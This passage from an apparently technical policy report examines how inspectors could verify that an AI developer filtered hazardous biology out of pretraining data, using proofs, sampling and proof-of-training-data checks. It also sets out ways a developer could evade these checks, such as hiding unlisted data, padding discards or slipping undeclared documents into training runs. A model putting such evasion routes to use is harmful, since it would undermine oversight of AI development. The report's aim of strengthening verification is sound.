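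The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. Song says the inspector has to trust the manufacturer's master keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to indirect snooping. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked signing key would undermine the guarantee, and cite an attack that extracted keys from Intel's enclaves. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, the H100's declared protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This gap is serious here because the party with a motive to attack the chip may have it in its own building for years.

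### Proving the run mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*). Here the developer would prove that the committed filter approves every document under the retained set's root. Roughly, the developer turns the calculation into a very large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values and answers random checks on them. A false step would almost certainly make some checks fail, so the inspector has to trust the mathematics but not the developer's hardware.

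Producing a proof takes far more work than checking one, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes, but it has quickly become faster. In November 2025, *DiFR* cited a system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. A year later, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one chip, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model normally.

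Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and a corpus would need millions. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active per token, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. According to Song, it takes 71 to 93 times as much compute as ordinary processing.

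Multiplying these penalties by the quarter of one percent from Deep Ignorance gives a rough idea of what each kind of evidence would cost:

| Way of repeating the filter run | Penalty | Cost relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run in a secured facility | none | 0.25% |
| Enclave on ordinary processors | 21.7 times | about 5% |
| Exact proof that is not zero-knowledge | 41–50 times | 10–12% |
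| Zero-knowledge proof | 71–93 times | 17–23% |

The proof figures are probably optimistic for a small classifier. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proving how a language model was trained. The smallest model tested, with 125 million parameters, needed 15.7 seconds for 512 tokens, and a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times as long, so small models need more proving time for their size. At the smallest model's rate, proving the classifier's work on 8.42% of the Deep Ignorance pretraining tokens would take about 360,000 machine-hours, some 23 times as many as training the model. A system designed for classifiers would presumably do better, but the estimates are very uncertain, ranging from a fifth of the training compute to 23 times as much.

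A proof would also have to cover the blocklist search on every document and tie the text to the committed root. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the parties would need to convert the classifier to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's converted model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.3% higher. If the parties adopted a whole-number classifier from the start, its scores would be exactly reproducible, so they would not need a tolerance band. They would have to measure recall on that version, however.

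Faster schemes prove only randomly chosen parts of a computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts a model's intermediate values into a Merkle tree and opens a few paths through it. Committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to prove a full run. But the opened paths reveal some of the model's weights and internal values, and anyone who alters only a little of the computation will probably escape detection. At Song's default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. That is acceptable for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but a filter violation can be much smaller. The 40,000 missed documents in the invented corpus are only 0.01% of it, so random checks would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one.

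Research has also concentrated on stages other than data preparation. Peng and colleagues sort the field into proofs of training, testing and use, with no category for preparing data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) identifies the step from raw data to training data as a gap and suggests proving AI-based filtering in zero knowledge. It found few attempts to prove any kind of data preparation, and those it describes cover basic operations such as sorting and joining tables. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove small fine-tuning runs at 17 to 31 seconds per step. They include preprocessing in the record that a developer commits to, but committing to a description of the preprocessing is weaker than proving that it happened. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, tie a model to a dataset that an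 authority has signed, but the authority would still need a way to know that the dataset had been filtered.

For now, a supervised repeat run looks much better than proofs when the parties can agree on who may enter the building. Proofs would be worth the effort mainly between states that would never give each other's inspectors access to the data.

### Planting test documents

An inspector can also test the pipeline from outside by writing documents that the agreed filter should clearly reject and putting them where the developer will collect them, such as on web pages its crawler visits. At the inspection, the developer must show that each planted document it collected is on the incoming list and in the discarded set. If 1% of incoming documents bypass the filter at random, 300 planted documents have a 95% chance of including at least one that bypassed it, by the same formula as for shards.

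Planted documents go through the whole process, including text extraction and splitting into chunks, so they can expose a failure that a repeat run on clean text would miss. They work only if the developer can't recognise them, because a developer that receives a labelled file of test documents will make sure its filter handles that file. Brundage and colleagues similarly want to keep audited companies from seeing tests, to stop them "teaching to the test".

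The documents must trigger the filter without containing dangerous information. They could use the vocabulary of virology to describe procedures that don't work, though the inspector would have to confirm beforehand that the committed filter rejects them. Some will never reach the hazard filter because the crawler doesn't visit the page or a quality filter removes them first. Text extraction will slightly change many of them, so their hashes won't match, and the inspector should search the developer's records for distinctive phrases instead.

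Each planted document tests the filter only on the route by which it enters the corpus. Planted web pages can't show whether the developer filtered a licensed textbook collection that it loads separately, and the most valuable biology may well come from such collections. The inspector could ask publishers to hide test documents in their deliveries, though they might refuse.

### Data that never enters the list

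All the checks on the records start from the incoming list. A Merkle tree can prove that a document is on the list, but not that the list is complete. If a developer keeps a second collection of journal articles on a separate server and never lists it, every hash will match, the sets will balance and a repeat run will find no discrepancy.

Planted documents give some protection, because finding one in the developer's storage but not on its list would expose the omission. Inspectors could also compare the list with crawler logs, invoices from data suppliers and the amount of storage in use. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend sampling logs at random and offering rewards to employees who report concealment. An engineer who loaded the missing collection may be the person most likely to reveal it.

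An unlisted collection matters only if the developer trains on it. Some researchers are therefore working on evidence that a model did not learn from particular data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) is one example. This work belongs with the problem of linking the screened corpus to the finished model.

### How much assurance each check can give

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how confident an auditor can be and how much deception the audit could withstand. They do not build the levels around data filters, but the access at each level suggests which checks would be possible:

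| Level | Access relevant to a filter | Possible checks | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Company statements and a few internal documents | Read the description of the filter and compare totals | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of logs, subsets of the training data, staff interviews | Reconcile sampled records and repeat the filter on some shards | Early to mid-2026 |
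| AAL-3, high | Training data, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Full reconciliation, a full repeat run and planted documents | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The same checks on trusted hardware, with a search for unlisted data | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-2, auditors assume that the parts they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Rerunning the filter on shards the developer selects would fit that level and would catch crashes and carelessness. A regulator that suspected a developer of hiding data would need at least AAL-3, and Brundage and colleagues call only AAL-4 "treaty-grade". The dates for these two levels assume substantial early investment.

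They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more and that audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The computing needed to rerun the filter would be a small part of either cost. A developer willing to open its corpus to a supervised visit could therefore offer a full rerun long before it was ready for the rest of an AAL-3 audit.

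## Sampling the retained and discarded documents

An inspector who reruns the agreed filter can detect that a developer skipped it, but not which hazardous documents the filter misses. If the classifier gives a hazardous laboratory protocol in Portuguese a score of 0.002, the protocol will score about the same on the rerun and pass again. Subject experts, perhaps with help from a more capable model, therefore have to judge a random sample and estimate from it how many hazardous documents remain.

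A sample of this kind measures how well the filter works. Keeping a hazardous article that the agreed filter scores below the threshold is a breach only if the agreement limits what the training data may contain, rather than just requiring the developer to run the filter. Either way, the inspector should choose the sample only after the developer has deposited the root for its retained documents.

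### How many retained documents to read

Suppose that a fraction *E* of the retained documents is hazardous. This is the elusion rate. As with unscreened shards, the probability that a random sample of *n* documents includes no hazardous one is

(1 − E)^n

If the inspector finds nothing in *n* documents, a high elusion rate becomes implausible, because it would have made a clean sample unlikely. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

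(1 − E)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − E) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *E*, ln(1 − E) is very close to −E, so

E ≈ 3/n

A clean sample of *n* documents therefore gives 95% confidence that the elusion rate is below about 3/n. The usual plus-or-minus formula doesn't work here because it gives a margin of zero when there are no hits. Drug regulators rely on the same rule. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, if a side effect never appears in a trial of *n* patients, the upper limit on its risk is 3/n. The rule also applies to subgroups, such as elderly patients, but then *n* is only the number of patients in the subgroup. Likewise, an inspector could not use a sample of 300,000 clean English documents to limit the elusion rate for Portuguese ones.

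In Deep Ignorance, the strong filter kept about 375 million pretraining documents. For a retained set of that size, clean samples would support these limits:

| Documents read, none hazardous | Upper limit on the elusion rate | Hazardous documents that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 37,500 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,750 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 375 |

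If 1 in 100,000 retained documents is hazardous, the inspector has to read about 300,000 retained documents for a 95% chance of finding one of the 3,750 hazardous documents.

The limit on the rate of hazardous documents doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, but the number that could remain grows with it. With a corpus ten times larger, a sample of 300,000 clean documents would still put the rate below 1 in 100,000, but 37,500 hazardous documents could remain. If the number of missed documents matters more than their share, as it may for large models, the sample has to grow with the corpus. To show that fewer than 40 hazardous documents remain among 375 million, an inspector would have to read about 27 million.

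The average document in that corpus has about 1,200 tokens. At an assumed two minutes per document, reading even a sample of 300,000 would take people 10,000 hours, or about three months for twenty full-time experts. A language model could do most of the reading. Baker and colleagues suggest that a capable model could inspect training data for a verifier, using technology that keeps both the data and the inspecting model confidential. The sample contains some 370 million tokens, so at an assumed $5 per million tokens, a model could read it for less than $2,000. Experts would then read everything the model flagged and a random share of what it passed.

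The model used to inspect the sample must not make the same mistakes as the filter. If an inspector judged the sample with Llama 3.3 70B, which O'Brien and colleagues used to label some of their classifier's training data, the model would tend to repeat the filter's mistakes, and the inspector would miss them.

Requiring a perfectly clean sample would also fail many good filters. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the inspector reads 300,000 documents. A filter four times better than the limit would still fail about half the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to be nearly 60 times better. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) reports the same problem with document searches in lawsuits. If the required recall is 70%, a search needs a true recall above 94% to have a better than even chance of passing a test that allows no hits. The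 developer can't simply ask for a fresh sample after failing, because each new attempt gives a bad filter another chance to pass.

Reading more documents and tolerating a few hits is fairer. Three hits in *n* documents give an upper limit of about 7.75/*n* on the rate, so a sample of 775,000 with no more than three hits would also put the rate below 1 in 100,000. A filter whose true rate is a quarter of that limit would then pass about 87% of the time. The extra reading mainly protects the developer, so the developer might reasonably pay for it.

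### What the discarded documents add

The discarded set is much smaller than the retained set and contains far more hazardous documents. The strong filter removed 34.5 million pretraining documents. If 345,000 of them (an invented figure) were truly hazardous, the filter's precision would be 1%, and a random sample of 10,000 discarded documents would contain about 100 hazardous ones. From that sample, the inspector could estimate with 95% confidence that the discarded set held between roughly 280,000 and 410,000 hazardous documents.

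The sample can also show whether a developer padded the discarded set. Suppose the parties expect the filter to remove about 8% of the corpus. A developer that secretly exempted a journal collection could still reach 8% by discarding spam. The inspector can check for this by running the agreed filter on the sampled discards, since it would keep most spam, which rarely contains two terms from a virology blocklist. If a tenth of the discarded set were padding, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include some. A large share of harmless text in the sample would not alone be evidence of padding, because the agreed filter also removes a great deal of harmless text.

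The two samples together give an estimate of recall on the developer's real corpus, which laboratory test sets cannot provide. If *D* is the number of hazardous documents in the discarded set and *M* the number in the retained set, then

recall = D / (D + M)

The inspector estimates *M* by multiplying the elusion rate by the size of the retained set. With 345,000 hazardous discards and 375 million retained documents, the results are:

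| Elusion rate | Hazardous documents retained | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,750 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37,500 | 90.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 47.9% |

With an elusion rate of 1 in 1,000, the filter in this case would have missed more than half the hazardous documents. An elusion rate is of little use unless it is compared with the share of documents that were hazardous before filtering.

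Checking a recall requirement can also take less reading than checking a strict limit on elusion. Finding no hazardous documents in a sample of 30,000 retained documents would put the elusion rate below 1 in 10,000 and recall above about 90%, or 88% if the discarded set held only 280,000 hazardous documents. Finding three in a larger sample of 300,000 would narrow the range, putting the number of missed documents between about 800 and 11,000 and recall between 97% and 99.8%.

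An inspector who skips the discarded sample and assumes that everything the filter removed was hazardous will badly overestimate recall. With 375,000 missed documents, the formula would give 34.5 million divided by 34.875 million, or 98.9%, for a filter whose real recall is 48%. The overestimate grows as the filter's precision falls.

Dimm prefers a more direct method: sample the whole corpus, read until the sample contains enough hazardous documents, and count how many of those the filter removed. With 400 hazardous documents, the estimate of recall is accurate to about five percentage points. But in the invented case with 98.9% recall, about 1 document in 1,175 is hazardous, so finding 400 would mean reading about 470,000. Dimm's procedure can stop earlier if the result is clear. For a target recall of 90%, the inspector first collects 25 hazardous documents. The filter passes if it removed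 all 25 and fails if it removed 20 or fewer. Otherwise the inspector continues to 50, 100, 200 and finally 400, with a narrower inconclusive range at each stage. Dimm chose these ranges so that a filter with recall below 85% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and one with recall above 95% has at most a 2.5% chance of failing. A very good filter could pass after the inspector reads about 29,000 documents, which gives the developer a reason to exceed the minimum.

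A developer could raise its measured recall without reducing the number of hazardous documents it misses. If it added 345,000 obviously hazardous papers to the incoming data and the filter removed them all, recall would rise from 90.2% to 94.8%, but the same 37,500 missed documents would remain in the training data. The elusion rate is just as easy to manipulate. Doubling the retained set by adding harmless web pages would halve the rate. An agreement should therefore also limit the estimated number of missed documents, which neither trick changes.

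### Reading more where misses are likely

An inspector who reads a simple random sample will spend almost all of it on recipes, sports reports and product pages. It is better to divide the retained set into groups, called strata, and read a larger share of the documents in the groups where misses are likely. These would include documents that only just passed the filter, documents from risky sources such as preprint collections and biology forums, and documents in languages the classifier wasn't trained on. Annealing data should have its own sample, just as it needs its own limit on missed documents.

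Because the inspector has read some groups more heavily than others, the hits can't simply be added up. The inspector scales up each group's hits separately and then adds the results:

M ≈ N₁ × k₁/n₁ + N₂ × k₂/n₂ + …

Here *N* is the number of documents in a group, *n* the number read and *k* the number found to be hazardous. With a blocklist that removes documents containing two listed terms, the groups and invented results might look like this:

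| Group of retained documents | Size | Read | Hazardous | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One listed term | 15 million | 20,000 | 3 | 2,250 |
| No listed terms, risky source | 10 million | 20,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 350 million | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 375 million | 60,000 | 5 | 3,250 |

Without the reweighting, the inspector would estimate 31,250 hazardous documents from five hits in 60,000, almost ten times too many. If the estimate of 3,250 is right, a simple random sample of 60,000 would probably have contained no hazardous documents. The five that the inspector found also show what kind of text gets through and how to improve the filter.

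But the last group makes the estimate much less precise. Even if all 20,000 documents sampled from it are clean, its elusion rate could be as high as 3 in 20,000, which in a group of 350 million is 52,500 hazardous documents. With 345,000 hazardous discards, recall could be anywhere from 86% to 99%. To lower the limit for this group to 3,500, the inspector would have to read 300,000 documents from it, as many as before. Stratified sampling is efficient when the hazardous documents that the filter missed scored just below its threshold. It helps much less with a hazardous document that the filter confidently scored as harmless, perhaps because it was written in plain words or in the wrong language, since its score is no different from a recipe's.

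A two-stage filter also leaves most documents without a score to sort by. The inspector could sort these by their number of listed terms, as in the table, or run the classifier on all of them to rank them. A second detector built on different principles would be better still, because it could flag a small group of documents for experts to read in full. The experts would find any hazardous documents that the filter missed and the second detector flagged, but the inspector would still need a random sample of the documents that both detectors passed.

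Grouping by source depends on the developer's records of where each document came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove the origin of a random sample of documents, for example by showing where each one appears in a public dataset or by asking the supplier to confirm it. They caution that the origins themselves could be compromised.

Experts could also search the retained set for particular methods or organisms that worry them. Any hazardous document they found would be evidence of a gap in the screening. However, documents found this way would not be a random sample, so the inspector could not use them to estimate how many others remain.

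### When the readers make mistakes

Reading a sample gives the true elusion rate only if the readers never err. Suppose that they recognise a share *s* of hazardous documents and correctly pass a share *c* of harmless ones. The share they label hazardous is then

E × s + (1 − E) × (1 − c)

If the elusion rate is 1 in 100,000, and readers catch 90% of hazardous documents but wrongly flag 1 harmless document in 1,000, they would report about 303 hits in a sample of 300,000. Only about three of those would be real, so the estimated rate would be about a hundred times too high. Subtracting the expected false alarms would not help much, because if the false-alarm rate were actually 1.1 in 1,000, there would be 30 more false alarms, about ten times the number of real hits.

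A panel of experts can correct false alarms by rereading the 303 documents that the readers flagged, which takes a few days. Missed hazardous documents are harder to correct because nobody rereads the 299,697 documents that the readers passed. If readers recognise only 80% of hazardous documents, the upper limit on the hazardous share after a clean sample of n documents rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. The inspector can measure the readers' recognition rate by hiding known hazardous documents in the sample and counting how many they catch. The hidden documents should include difficult ones, since readers who spot every gain-of-function paper might still pass a forum post about culturing cells.

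Readers may also become less careful when almost everything they read is harmless. Dimm warns that a shift in their standards matters most when they read only documents the classifier rejected as irrelevant, because each borderline document they judge irrelevant then makes the search look better. A single such decision can turn a failed zero-hit test into a pass. One remedy is to shuffle retained and discarded documents together and hide which set each came from. In the invented case, adding 10,000 discarded documents to a sample of 300,000 retained ones would raise the number of hazardous documents from about 3 to about 103, giving readers more to find. Any change in their standards would also affect both sets.

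Some disagreements will be differences of judgement rather than mistakes. One virologist may consider a review article on how coronaviruses enter cells hazardous, while another considers it ordinary background. With only three or four hits at stake, each side would have a strong motive to dispute every one. The agreement should therefore include labelling rules with worked examples and, before anyone has seen a result, name a neutral person to settle disputes.

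### China's sampling standard

China already has a national standard with sample sizes and pass rates for AI training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025), in *Cybersecurity Technology*, set safety requirements for public generative AI services. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its definition of training data includes both pretraining and later training, and it requires providers to filter all of it for "illegal and unhealthy information". An appendix marked "for reference" describes how to check the result:

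| Check | Amount examined | Required pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| People read a random sample | At least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% |
| Keywords or classifiers scan a random sample | At least 10% of each type of data | 98% |

Providers must also sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy. For the keyword checks, the appendix recommends a list of at least 10,000 terms, updated weekly.

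These pass rates are too lenient for a hazard filter, because hazardous documents are rare. In a text corpus of 375 million documents, a pass rate of 96% would allow 15 million bad documents, and a rate of 98% would allow 7.5 million. If 0.1% of a corpus were hazardous biology and the rest were clean, the corpus would score about 99.9% and pass both checks without any filter. A stricter pass rate would not make the manual check suitable for rare material. Even if all 4,000 sampled items were clean, the statistical upper limit on bad documents would be 3 in 4,000, or about 280,000 across the corpus.

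The 10% scan is large enough, because even if only 40 hazardous documents remained in the corpus, a random tenth would include at least one of them 98.5% of the time. But the scan would find only documents that match its keywords or that its classifiers flag. If the provider scanned with the same tools it had used to filter the data, it would only be repeating part of the original filtering.

The standard also targets different content. Its 29 listed risks for training data include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, several kinds of discrimination, and infringement of intellectual property. The list includes promotion of terrorism but does not name biological weapons. A tolerance of a few percent may make sense for insults and false advertising, which are common and do little harm per page, but it would make no sense for instructions that could be dangerous in a single copy.

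The standard shows that a government can set sample sizes and pass marks for training data in a technical document, and can combine rules for whole sources with rules for single items. It doesn't show whether providers follow those rules. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China's AI industry.

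### Document review in American lawsuits

US courts have more experience with testing a classifier when the two sides distrust each other. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests. A large company may have millions to search, so its lawyers often use a classifier, a practice called technology-assisted review. The company has a motive to miss damaging documents, and its opponent can't search the files itself.

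The documents that the search does not select are called the null set or discard pile. They correspond to a hazard filter's retained set, since in both cases they are the documents that the classifier let go, and the term "elusion" comes from this field. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.*, considered whether a drug company had to sample its null set after a keyword search. The company objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it, and the court found a random sample reasonable and proportionate. The plaintiffs had proposed a sample with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2%. The usual formula for such a sample, with margin *e*, is

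n = 1.96² × 0.25 / e²

which gives about 2,400 documents. The law firm Sidley quotes a court-appointed expert who put the typical size at 1,000 to 2,400. For a hazard filter, a margin of two percentage points would be hopeless, since 2% of 375 million is 7.5 million documents.

The most detailed protocol comes from an antitrust case against chicken producers. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered each party that used a classifier to validate its search as follows:

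1. The party draws 500 random documents from those it identified as relevant, 500 from those its human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 from those the classifier excluded from human review.
2. It mixes all 3,000 and removes any sign of where each came from or how anyone had labelled it.
3. A lawyer who knows the case judges every document afresh.
4. The party scales up the results from each group and calculates recall.
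5. It gives the other side the results, along with every relevant document in the sample that it had missed, unless the document is legally privileged.

Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate search, but it is not a pass mark. The parties also had to consider how important the missed documents were, and to continue the search if a substantial number of them added something new. A neutral special master would settle any disputes.

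Most of this procedure would transfer well to hazard filtering, especially the blind mixing, the separate samples and the attention to what the missed documents contain. Its sample sizes, however, would be too small. If 2,000 retained documents contained nothing hazardous, as many as 562,500 hazardous documents could still remain among 375 million. If the filter had discarded 345,000 hazardous documents, its recall could then be as low as 38%. At 1% precision, a sample of 500 discarded documents would include only about five hazardous ones. Lawyers can use small samples because relevant documents are common in their collections.

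A sample that turns up only a few relevant documents gives an imprecise estimate of how many were missed. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, gives a litigation example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) could then be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.81%, and recall (the share of relevant documents that were found) from 83% to 99%. The article describes this precision as more than adequate, but for a hazard filter it would leave the number of missed documents uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

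Litigators have also learned not to sample the discard pile alone. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who has advised plaintiffs, describes an invented case in which a sample of the discard pile suggests recall of 76%. Sampling the reviewers' decisions as well lowers the estimate to 37%, because the reviewers had wrongly rejected some 300,000 relevant documents. The article also cites a June 2026 study by Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave, in which a tool's reported recall was 100% based on its discard pile, but 64% based on a blind sample of the whole collection. If an agreement on hazard filtering let the developer's staff review flagged documents and release some of them, the inspector would need to sample the released documents separately.

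Courts don't always grant access to such tests. In mid-2026, the plaintiffs in an antitrust case against LinkedIn asked for elusion estimates from the company's AI review tool. The judge refused, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (2026) points out that the plaintiffs therefore had to identify a deficiency before they could see the quality figures. Two days later, in a case between the Federal Trade Commission and Uber, the same district court ordered Uber to hand over a sample of documents labelled irrelevant. The legal software company DISCO attributes the difference to the lack of agreed transparency terms in the Uber case and a specific challenge to the tool's results. Inspectors of a pretraining filter need to sample documents to find faults, so the agreement has to give them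 the right to sample from the start, without requiring them to identify a fault first.

In a third case, a lawsuit against the chip maker Cerebras, the parties agreed on a protocol in advance. *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) describes the protocol, which a judge approved in July 2026. A party that uses AI to review documents must disclose the model, its version, its instructions and any types of document it skips, and must report changes to the instructions within three business days. The party must also sample the documents that the AI excludes, with an expected elusion rate of no more than 3%. An agreement on hazard filtering could use the disclosure rules almost unchanged, but an elusion rate of 3% would allow more than 11 million hazardous documents in a retained set of 375 million.

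The comparison with lawsuits also fails because treaties between rival states involve less trust and more secrecy. In the chicken case, the party under test supplied the expert and drew the sample, and the order treated its collection of documents as complete. A judge can sanction lawyers who cheat, but there may be no comparable authority over a state that cheats on a treaty. The order also required each party to give its opponent the relevant documents it had missed. With a hazard filter, those would be the most dangerous documents in the sample, and rival states might not want to show them to each other.

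## Connecting the screened corpus to the trained model

A developer could pass every check on its corpus and still train on different data, such as an older unfiltered copy or the retained set plus 4,000 undeclared virology papers. The inspector therefore needs evidence about the training run.

Existing methods are fairly good at confirming that a model learned from the declared data, but much weaker at ruling out small undeclared additions, which matter most for a hazard filter.

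### Proof of training data

Research on this problem largely builds on *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). The paper defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a given set of weights.

The inspector can check short stretches of training by repeating them and comparing the results, but repeating the whole run is impractical. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, a few training steps from a known starting point, on known documents, come out the same apart from rounding. Over a long run, these rounding differences would add up, so even a faithful repeat would end with slightly different weights. Choi and colleagues also point out that a government repeating every model's full run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

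The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer hashes every document in its dataset and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each segment of the run.
4. The inspector receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and confirms that the starting weights and the order follow from it.
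5. For every segment, the inspector takes about 1% of the documents and tests whether the next checkpoint has learned them.
6. The inspector measures how far the weights moved in each segment and looks for outliers.
7. The inspector retrains the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The seed prevents a developer from training on one dataset and later composing another to fit the same checkpoints. Changing a single character in any document produces a completely different training order, so the substitute dataset would not match the run. Choi and colleagues suggest computing the seed from a Merkle tree. The developer could then use the root it deposited for its retained set as the input, which would tie the run directly to the screened corpus.

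Step 5 relies on a side effect of training. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the advantage is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. In an honest run, *M* jumps at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the document. The effect becomes clearer in larger models. In a model with 1 billion parameters, Choi and colleagues could still see it with only 0.1% of the documents.

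These tests take about 1.3% of the original training compute, excluding any retraining. They require four loss calculations for each of 1% of the documents, and each calculation takes about a third of the compute needed to train on a document (4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%).

The procedure works well against a developer that pretrains a model on unfiltered data and then presents it as the later part of a filtered run. At the join, the weights change much more than they do between other neighbouring checkpoints, and the later checkpoints show no trace of the segments before the join. The developer could hide the jump in the weights by inserting blends of the two models, but these fail the test in step 5 because they have not learned the documents claimed for them.

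A more careful developer would train on every declared document in the declared order and slip a few undeclared ones in between.

### How large an addition the tests have caught

Choi and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, in 18 segments, and added undeclared data to one segment at a time. They repeated the experiment with a 70-million-parameter model from the Pythia series.

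| Undeclared data | Share of one segment | Share of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, more text from the same source | 50% | 2.8% |
| GPT-2, computer code from GitHub | 5% | 0.28% |
| Pythia, more text from the same source | 3.1% | about 0.02% |
| For comparison: 4,000 papers added to 400 million documents | depends on placement | 0.001% |

The test in step 5 detected none of the additions to GPT-2, because an inspector can't measure whether a model has learned a document unless they know of that document. The additions made the weights move further than usual, although in the Pythia experiment this was clear only for a segment in the middle of the run. Retraining gave the firmest evidence, because the retrained weights ended up further from the developer's checkpoint than rounding could explain.

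As a share of the run, the 4,000 papers are about 20 times smaller than the smallest addition tested and 280 times smaller than the GitHub addition. If the run were divided into 143 segments, as Pythia's was, and the developer put all the papers in one, they would make up only 0.14% of that segment. A clean result would therefore not show that the developer had left such papers out. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check that uses much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a change of a few data points, and that their method does not yet cover small additions.

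Retraining caught even the smallest addition tested, so the experiments do not show that small additions always escape detection. The smallest addition that retraining can detect depends on how much honest reruns differ, and nobody can infer that variation for a frontier model from a 70-million-parameter one.

The method also seems well suited to detecting larger violations. The strong filter in Deep Ignorance removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If a developer secretly restored all of them, spread evenly across the run, every segment would grow by about 9%, well within the range of the tests. No segment would stand out, but retraining almost any one should expose the addition. This is why step 7 includes random segments.

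A developer might also leave out some declared documents to make room for undeclared ones, so that the weights move a normal distance. Choi and colleagues simulated omissions of 5%, 50% and 95% of a segment. Their test measures the percentage of claimed documents that show almost no jump in *M*, defined as a jump as small as those of the lowest tenth of held-out documents. If the developer had omitted all the claimed documents, about 10% of them would fall that low, so dividing the observed percentage by 10% gives an upper estimate of the share omitted. With only 1% of the data, the test consistently separated honest GPT-2 segments from those with small omissions. It worked less well on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. On a 1-billion-parameter model with widely spaced checkpoints, it gave an upper estimate of about 5% even for an honest run, which is far more than the share a developer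 would omit by swapping 4,000 documents.

Choi and colleagues note that a developer could also edit the weights slightly by hand, or lower the learning rate (the size of each update) for a while to disguise a large change. Baker and colleagues add that research has concentrated on how developers might cheat with data, starting weights and checkpoints, and has neglected how they might cheat with training code. They note that an inspector who could rule out large undeclared computing jobs would also limit the effort a developer could put into forging a record.

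### Replaying training exactly

Inspectors who replay a training step have to allow for rounding differences, so small additions to the data can go undetected. If the replay had to match the original bit for bit, even one extra document in the step would cause a mismatch.

*OPEN-1B* describes the most thorough attempt so far. Gensyn, a company that builds software for distributed AI, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens in a way that lets anyone replay any of its 80,957 steps and get identical results, even on a different type of chip. It published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Like Verde, the software does arithmetic in a fixed order, and the order of the documents depends only on the seed and the list of data files. One machine can replay a step by doing the work of each of the 48 original chips in turn. Gensyn argues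 that earlier, approximate methods could miss a backdoor that needs only a few documents.

This precision made training about five times as expensive as it is with ordinary optimised software. A frontier developer would probably refuse to pay that, though Gensyn expects to reduce the overhead.

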